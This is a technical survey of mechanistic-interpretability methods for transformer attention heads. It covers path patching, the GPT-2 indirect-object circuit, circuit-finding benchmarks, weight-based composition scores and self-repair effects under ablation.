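Ablating or patching $a$ without holding anything else fixed measures its total effect, because the network recomputes everything after $a$. Measuring the direct effect requires holding $b$ fixed. Patching $b$ with its value from the run where $a$ is 0 gives the effect through $b$, but only because $b$ has no other inputs in this example. In a transformer, switching between two prompts usually changes many of $b$'s inputs at once, and patching $b$ brings in all of those changes.

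The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because this network is linear. If the output were $y = ab$, the direct, indirect and total effects would each be 1.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route at a time. To measure how a sending head affects a receiver through the direct route between them, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save all the activations.
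2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its original output. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to this recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. Step 2 recomputes the feedforward blocks, so a "direct" route between heads may pass through them.

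### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used this method to study how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the main wrong answer is the subject, "John". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. The second prompt was the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

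Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) contributed most to the right answer. These name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logits of the names they attend to, which works against the right answer.

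Name movers also have to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence this. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

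The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed or reversed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. With both reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The signal about position had more than twice the effect of the signal about the name.

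Wang and colleagues used path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values to trace the position signal back to earlier heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads, using output from previous-token heads, attend as usual to the word after it ("went"). When the researchers altered only the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

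The model thus detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these heads account for the behaviour. They compared the whole model's average logit difference with the average when they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. A circuit is faithful if the two averages are close. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They left all the feedforward blocks in place for this test, and the model can't do the task if all the blocks after the first are ablated.

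Faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup. If a model has two circuits that can each do the task, either one alone would pass. Completeness therefore requires that removing any set of heads $K$ from the circuit has about the same result as removing it from the model:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

If a model has two redundant circuits and the researcher has found only one, removing that one leaves nothing in $C$, but the model still works. $C$ has too many subsets to test them all. The gap between $C$ and the model after removing $K$ from both was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for sets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

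Minimality asks whether each head $v$ in the circuit is needed. It requires some $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, but for some of them the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but it did much worse when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. So faithfulness alone does not reliably show which components a model uses.

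The explanation also led to a correct prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kind of circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. They also studied a task in which the model must name the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for identifying indirect objects.

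### Path patching without freezing

Nguyen and colleagues use a variant of path patching that freezes nothing. They replace the sender's output in a clean run, let everything recompute, and record the receiver's new output. They then insert only that output into another clean run. This measures how much of the sender's influence on the answer passes through the receiver, whether it reaches the receiver directly or through other components.

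Adding an intermediate head $c$ to the earlier network shows the difference:

$$c = a, \qquad b = c, \qquad y = 2a + 3b$$

There is now no direct connection from $a$ to $b$. If $a$ changes from 1 to 0 with $c$ frozen, $b$ stays at 1, so Wang and colleagues' method gives no effect. If $c$ is not frozen, $c$ and then $b$ fall to 0. Inserting this value of $b$ into a clean run lowers $y$ from 5 to 2, an effect of 3. Nguyen and colleagues call their measure a "total effect", but it leaves out the effect of 2 that reaches $y$ without passing through $b$.

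They therefore describe the links in their diagrams as causal dependencies between heads, and say that these links don't establish direct communication. They also note that the score can't exceed the receiver's own influence on the answer. A head that strongly affects a weak receiver will thus rank below one that slightly affects a strong receiver.

### Focused attention without an effect

A head's attention pattern is much easier to inspect than its effect, but a sharply focused pattern doesn't guarantee that the head is important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables, tested on synthetic data with $y = ab + c$. In the first layer, Head 0 and Head 2 had equally focused attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 0 means that all the attention goes to one place.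 Yet ablating Head 0 had almost no effect, while ablating Head 2 had about five times the effect of ablating any other head in any layer.

This doesn't prove that Head 0 is idle, because other heads may have compensated for it, but its attention pattern didn't predict its importance. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much larger scale in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*. In pattern-completion puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, many heads in Llama-3.1-70B attend mostly to the odd symbol out. Zeroing the 800 heads that best fit this description, about 16% of the total, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas zeroing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

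### Gradient approximations

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every pair of prompts, and testing connections between components takes many more. Attribution patching, the slope-based approximation that Kramár and colleagues found can go wrong in attention heads, estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts, and then uses one backward pass to find how fast the measurement $m$ changes with each component's output $h$. The estimated effect of replacing $h(p)$ with $h(p')$ is

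$$(h(p) - h(p')) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{p}$$

which assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one value to the other. Suppose $m = \max(0, h)$ and $h$ changes from 1 to −1. The true effect is 1. The slope is 1 at the start, so the estimate is $2 \times 1 = 2$, while the slope at the other end would give $2 \times 0 = 0$. The method of integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the way. Here the average approaches 1/2 as the number of points grows, so the estimate approaches the correct answer.

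The accuracy of the approximation depends on the components. For attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between attribution patching and exact patching, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weaker gradient methods ranked heads much like the best methods, which included exact patching, but ranked feedforward blocks quite differently. Some methods change how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of a network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests one of them, RelP, as a replacement for integrated gradients and reports that it works well on the connections between heads and feedforward blocks in Llama 3.1.

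### How circuit-finding methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set out to compare these methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a second prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced, then the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

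$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The benchmark summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes with two metrics. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower scores are better and mean that circuits behave more like the full model.

In a 2025 comparison by Mueller and colleagues, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best overall. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) was 0.03, close to the 0.02 of exact patching and far below the 0.75 of random circuits. In Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG scored 0.02 or lower, while exact patching scored 0.49. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Both methods test connections one at a time, which may not predict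 what happens when many change together.

Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported that averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team got good CMD scores by dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was worse than that of EAP-IG (0.45 versus 0.14).

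Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for each component. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, mostly replaces the components that rank too low to fit, and adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the right answer. But a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of only 1, so an average of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits.

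In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, which corrupts sets of heads at once and learns which sets do the most damage. Summed over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 on $1 - \mathrm{CMD}$. MAttr scored 1.0, because CMD penalises circuits that overshoot.

They also ran five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ranking only attention heads. They measured faithfulness, removal (how much corrupting the circuit harms the task) and specificity (that harm minus the average harm to other tasks). The averages below give more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting. Methods marked "signed" rank heads that promote the right answer above heads that suppress it.

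| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner was barely better than exact patching here, so its main advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its slowest task took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, but on the two smaller models it was 2–8 times slower than exact patching. EAP-IG, the best method of 2025, came last of these five when ranking heads instead of connections. MAttr almost matched JuntaLearner on faithfulness but did worse on removal and specificity. This fits how the methods are trained, since MAttr replaces everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test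 does, while JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit, as the removal test does.

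## Can the weights alone show which attention heads depend on each other?

Path patching measures whether one head affects another on a chosen set of prompts, and the result could differ on other prompts. A network's weights are the same for every prompt, so if they showed which heads depend on which, researchers could map these dependencies without running the model. Most attempts to do this compare the directions that one head writes to the residual stream with the directions that a later head reads from it.

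### Q-, K- and V-composition

Call the earlier head the writer and the later one the reader. Let $u_i$ be what the writer adds to the stream at position $i$, and let $r_i$ be everything else there, so that $x_i = r_i + u_i$. The reader's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

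In the K-composition term, $r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$, the writer's output enters the reader's key. In the Q-composition term, $u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j$, it enters the reader's query. In $u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$, it enters both. All three terms can be present at once.

V-composition changes what the reader copies but not where it attends. If the reader attends to position $j$, it copies part of $u_j$, which the writer may have copied from another position. The two heads then act as a virtual attention head, one of the two-head terms in the path expansion. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a virtual head, because they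 change where the reader attends.

### The composition score

The writer's output is always its OV matrix times some vector, so K-composition depends on the product of the reader's QK matrix and the writer's OV matrix. The composition score measures the size of that product relative to the sizes of the two matrices:

$$C(R, W) = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the writer's OV matrix. $R$ is the reader's QK matrix for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and the reader's OV matrix for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

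Interpreting a score requires a baseline for what would arise by chance. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026; not the Wang of the indirect-object study) later proved that if the two heads' directions are randomly oriented relative to each other, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so a typical chance score is $\sqrt{1/768}$, or about 0.036.

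A two-dimensional example shows what the score can miss. Let the writer be $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, which multiplies direction 1 by 10 and leaves direction 2 unchanged. Suppose the signal on real inputs varies only along direction 2, so the writer receives $(0, s)$ and writes $(0, s)$.

| Reader | Product $RW$ | Score | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ | $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$ | $s$ |
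| $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0)$ | $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$ | 0 |

The reader with the low score may depend entirely on the writer, while the reader with the near-perfect score receives nothing from it. Wang explains this with an identity showing that $C^2$ is an average of the squared cosines between the directions written and the directions read, weighted by the square of how strongly the matrices amplify those directions. In this example, direction 1 has 100/101 of the writer's weight, whether or not any signal travels along it.

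The score also depends on arbitrary units. Suppose we measure direction 1 of the stream in units ten times as large. The writer becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, and the reader that uses direction 1 becomes $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0)$ to compensate. Both readers compute the same thing as before, but both scores are now about 0.71, which is the chance level in two dimensions. Similarly, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that composition scores in GPT-2 small changed substantially after a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights without changing the model's predictions.

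Finally, the overall size of each matrix cancels out of the scores. Shrinking a head's output weights by a factor of a thousand leaves its scores unchanged, even though its direct effect on every later head shrinks by the same factor.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first used the score on a small two-layer transformer with no feedforward blocks. In their published figure, the only large scores were for K-composition, and they all involved the same first-layer head. From the attention patterns, they found that this head attended mainly to the previous token and that the second-layer heads reading from it were induction heads.

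An induction head uses the previous-token head's record to find what followed the current token last time. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

The score alone can't establish this mechanism, because it ignores sign. Replacing $R$ with $-R$ leaves the score unchanged, but a head that attended to matches would now avoid them. So Elhage and colleagues also examined eigenvalues. They multiplied out the K-composition term to get a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how much a current token raises attention to positions that follow a particular earlier token. If a head attends to matches, the eigenvalues of this matrix should be mostly positive. If the head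 also copies the tokens it attends to, the eigenvalues of the matrix from attended token to predicted token should be mostly positive too. Every induction head in the model scored very high on both tests. This is stronger evidence than a large composition score, because a large score doesn't make positive eigenvalues likely. It isn't proof, though, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head should copy.

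The published figure turned out to contain an error. To save computing time, the software reordered chains of matrix products. That is safe for eigenvalues and for the trace, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $AB$ is zero but $BA = A$ has norm 1. The software had in effect measured how far the reader's query uses the same directions that the writer moves information into. That is just what induction requires, so the figure highlighted induction and filtered out other composition. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

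The evidence against V-composition in this model comes from the repeated-run ablation described earlier, not from that figure. The ablation tests all the virtual heads together, so it would also have shown the effect of many small contributions that add up.

### Splitting heads into singular components

The score worked less well on a real language model. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on head pairs in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had linked, most of them in the indirect-object circuit. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with random heads.

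Merullo and colleagues suspected that heads communicate through only a few directions, which get lost when one number summarises the whole matrix. They split each matrix with the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, a_k b_k^{\top}$$

Each component reads one direction, $b_k$, and writes one direction, $a_k$, with strength $s_k$. The components are ordered from strongest to weakest. Merullo and colleagues then computed the composition score for one component at a time. The strength $s_k$ cancels out, so a component's score doesn't depend on how strong it is. In the two-dimensional example, the writer splits into $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$. Their scores with the reader $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ are 0 and 1, which makes the channel easy to see, whereas the whole writer scored only 0.10.

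The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads steer name mover 9.9 away from the repeated name through its queries. Among the components of head 8.6, component 2 had a score with head 9.9 that was 5 standard deviations above average. The other S-inhibition heads each had one dominant component as well, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that stood out in its V-composition with these heads. Counting from zero, the channels were number 6 in head 7.9, number 2 in head 8.6 and number 1 in head 8.10, so none was the strongest component in its head.

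Merullo and colleagues then tested these channels by setting one singular value at a time to zero and measuring how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name ("Mary") than to the first mention of the wrong one ("John"). Removing the component with the highest composition score usually cut this difference by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. In another test, they kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the strongest components instead. So the weights helped identify which of a head's 64 components carried the signal.

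Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes also controlled the signal directly. Large multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and large multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second. This matches the position signal that path patching had found.

*Talking Heads* also reports a failure. Previous-token head 4.11 feeds into the keys of induction head 5.5, but none of 4.11's components stood out, possibly because of the kind of information it passes on. A position signal needs only one or two directions, whereas a previous-token head has to convey which of some 50,000 tokens it saw. That probably takes many directions, so no single one would dominate.

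The method also flagged a component that matters little for the indirect-object task. When Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that might influence 9.9, the strongest match was component 8.3.0, but removing it changed the attention difference on indirect-object sentences by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something else. It attends strongly to "pork" after "I see the pork. I am eating", but not if the last word is "drinking". Adding a large multiple of the component's output to the stream raised 9.9's attention to such words slightly on average, though the results varied a lot between examples. The high score may still reflect a real connection between the two heads.

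*Beyond Components* (2025) later supported the idea of narrow channels, finding that most heads in the indirect-object circuit act along only a few singular directions. On a separate task, changing the signal along such directions flipped the model's choice of gendered pronoun every time. However, the method learns which directions matter by running the model on the task, so it doesn't rely on weights alone.

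### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues take a different approach. They ignore how strongly a head uses each direction and only ask how far two sets of directions overlap. For Q-composition, let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the writer's output matrix $W_O$ can write, and let $U'$ do the same for everything the reader's query matrix $W_Q$ can read. The projection kernel is

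$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions per head. The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest between any direction in one space and any direction in the other, $\theta_2$ is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. In GPT-2 small, $m$ is 64, so the kernel runs from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 64 for identical ones, and random spaces overlap by about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

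The kernel is a rescaled version of the squared composition score in which every direction has strength 1. In the two-dimensional example, the same formula gives both readers an overlap of 1 with the writer. Unlike the composition score, the kernel detects the weak channel, but it doesn't show which channel carries the signal.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.885 for Q-composition, 0.844 for K-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. But they rank the top pairs, which researchers mostly care about, differently. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186, respectively.

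Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two rankings using the 36 heads with a known role in the indirect-object task. For each ranking of all head pairs, they measured how concentrated these heads were near the top, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, because the 36 heads are a quarter of the total.

| Type of composition | Projection kernel | Composition score |
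|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| K | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| V | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The projection kernel did better than the composition score on all three types of composition, and the composition score was hardly better than chance except on K-composition. But on V-composition, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity beat both, scoring 0.41 and 0.43. The kernel's average was also higher than the composition score's in BLOOM-560M (0.268 versus 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 versus 0.190). In a two-layer model like that of Elhage and colleagues, the kernel was large only between the top induction head and each of two previous-token heads. The composition score stood out for just one of these pairs and was higher for many other pairs.

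The kernel also led to the new finding that head 4.7 in GPT-2 small overlaps with an unusually large number of earlier and later heads. Its attention pattern showed that it mostly attends to its own position, so it reads from the residual stream and writes back to the same place. That makes it look like a relay, but the stream would carry the same information forward without it. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not determine how much the head adds.

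### Is agreement with known heads causal evidence?

Causal evidence supports most of the labels in this comparison, because Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues added some previous-token and induction heads based on attention patterns alone. But the labels identify individual heads, not dependencies between them, so a ranking gets credit for a pair of labelled heads whether or not the two interact.

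Heads that do similar jobs probably use similar directions. The projection kernel is large between heads 10.0 and 11.2, which both copy names, and between 10.7 and 11.10, which both suppress them. These heads may affect each other, or they may overlap only because they both deal with names. Yamagiwa and colleagues' results show that overlap can reflect a shared job. When they compared weights of the same type, such as one head's output matrix with another's, the kernel was again the best at grouping heads of the same class. Two output matrices can't pass anything to each other, so communication can't directly explain this grouping.

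The comparison can also be unfair to a measure, because it counts a high-scoring pair of unlabelled heads as a mistake even if one strongly affects the other in another task. And the kernel misses some links that experiments have found. Connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads don't appear even among the top 30 for each type of composition.

I would therefore treat agreement with labelled heads as evidence that a measure is useful for searching, but as weak evidence about any particular pair. A better test would be to path-patch the connections in a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring pairs and check whether the score predicts the size of the effect. Merullo and colleagues' experiments come closer to this test because they removed a specific channel and measured the change in the head that reads from it. But deleting a component removes it for every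 later part of the model, so some of its effect on head 9.9 could have come indirectly through other parts.

### A map of every pair

Wang computed the composition score for every possible connection between heads, neurons and the input and output matrices in seven models. This took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small on a consumer graphics card. In that model, 55% of head pairs had K-composition scores at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% had scores at least two below. For V-composition, the figures were 25% and 65%. Before training, only 2–3% were that far from chance in either direction. Training therefore leaves most pairs of heads either aligned or misaligned, so a score above chance is weak evidence that a particular pair matters.

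Wang used a stricter standard to choose connections, comparing each pair of heads with other pairs that had the same connection type and were the same number of layers apart. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads (three types for each pair in different layers), and 1,051 passed. Previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K-composition score with each of the model's five induction heads. The whole-matrix score detected the connection that Merullo and colleagues' component scores had missed, which fits the idea that this channel is spread over many directions.

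A standard clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five groups. One of these groups, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads. To test this group, Wang fed the model random sequences of 128 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy than the original. Mean-ablating the 30 heads removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, so grouping heads by their weights also found other heads that contribute to copying.

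The ablation experiment is good causal evidence that the group matters for copying, but weaker evidence about the connections within the group, because ablating a head cuts all of its connections. Wang also chose this group because its function was already known, so the experiment doesn't show that the other four groups are meaningful.

### What the weights leave out

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". The signals that occur depend on the inputs and the rest of the network, and a strong connection can exist before anything uses it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked K-composition scores while training a two-layer model. The scores between the heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads began to rise between steps 900 and 6,500, before the researchers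 could measure any sign of induction in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

Normalisation also limits what the weights alone can show. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold the rescaling before each block into the neighbouring weights, except for the division by the size of the stream vector, which varies with the input. A vector of length 5 from the writer is a large contribution to a stream vector of length 10 but a small one to a stream vector of length 100, yet the composition score is the same in both cases. Even a score of exactly zero doesn't rule out an effect, because the writer can make the stream vector longer, which shrinks everything else that the reader receives after normalisation.

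The score also ignores everything between the two heads. A feedforward block can turn the earlier head's output into something the later head uses, which creates a dependence that the score can't detect. Other heads can erase the output before it reaches the later head. In GELU-4L, for example, layer 2 erases most of what head L0H2 writes.

In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues say that this prevents them from computing Q- and K-composition scores cleanly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) handles each distance separately. It splits a head's QK matrix into parts and calculates how much each pair of parts adds to the attention score on a given prompt. These contributions add up exactly to the full score, so they show which parts of the matrix are active on that prompt.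 But calculating them requires running the model, as does building attribution graphs, which trace the features that a model uses on one prompt.

The weights can provide a shortlist of connections to test by path patching. Testing 1,051 connections is far easier than testing 28,512, and the shortlist may include some that no one would have found by starting from a familiar task. Such a test can also separate the three types of composition. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a tiny model with two layers of one head each on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task, then subtracted the first layer's output from one of the second head's inputs at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the output was removed from the queries, 93% from the values and 27% from the keys.

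So the second head depends on the first mainly through its queries and values. But subtracting the first layer's output from the queries must have done more than remove information, because the model was then almost never right, while picking one of the six names at random would be right a sixth of the time. The subtraction probably gave the second head inputs unlike any in training, which pushed it towards wrong answers.

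## When do interventions give the wrong picture of dependence?

An intervention shows how a network responds to one change, which may differ from how the network works without it. Disabling a component that the network normally uses can have little effect because another component takes over. An intervention can also put the network into a state that no input produces, making a component look important even though it has no role in ordinary runs.

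### Redundant causes

As the comparison of corrupting and restoring showed, ablating one component may not change the output if another can perform the same function. If $y = \max(a, b)$ and both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A search that ablates one component at a time would miss both.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers took on this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination, when they adopted the counterfactual theory of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock caused it to break.

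Two components don't have to be perfect substitutes for this to happen. Mueller points out that it is enough for their combined effect to level off. For example, let two neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ feed a third:

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3)}}$$

When both neurons are at 1, $B$ is almost exactly 1. Setting either one to 0 lowers $B$ by only 0.05, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.95.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference. There is better evidence for backups, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock did nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. In a network, ablating the backup has no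 effect because it is inactive, and ablating the main component has little effect because the backup replaces it.

### Self-repair

In the best-known case, Wang and colleagues ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, and backup name movers made up for nearly all of the loss. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

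They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated, meaning that its output is replaced with one from a different prompt and everything after it is recomputed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and might also disrupt later layers.

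Later layers compensated in two ways. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, led attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

These two kinds of compensation have different implications for causal claims. Suppose a component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the earlier component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This correctly measures the component's total effect, and there is no hidden substitute. McGrath and colleagues illustrate a true backup with a toy model. Given an input $u$, a component normally outputs $x = u$, and a backup $r$ is added to give $y = x + r$. The backup is 0 when $x = u$ and switches to $u$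 otherwise. In ordinary runs, $x$ supplies the whole output, but setting $x$ to 0 makes $r$ equal to $u$, so the output doesn't change. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure how later components respond, as well as the final output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

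$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

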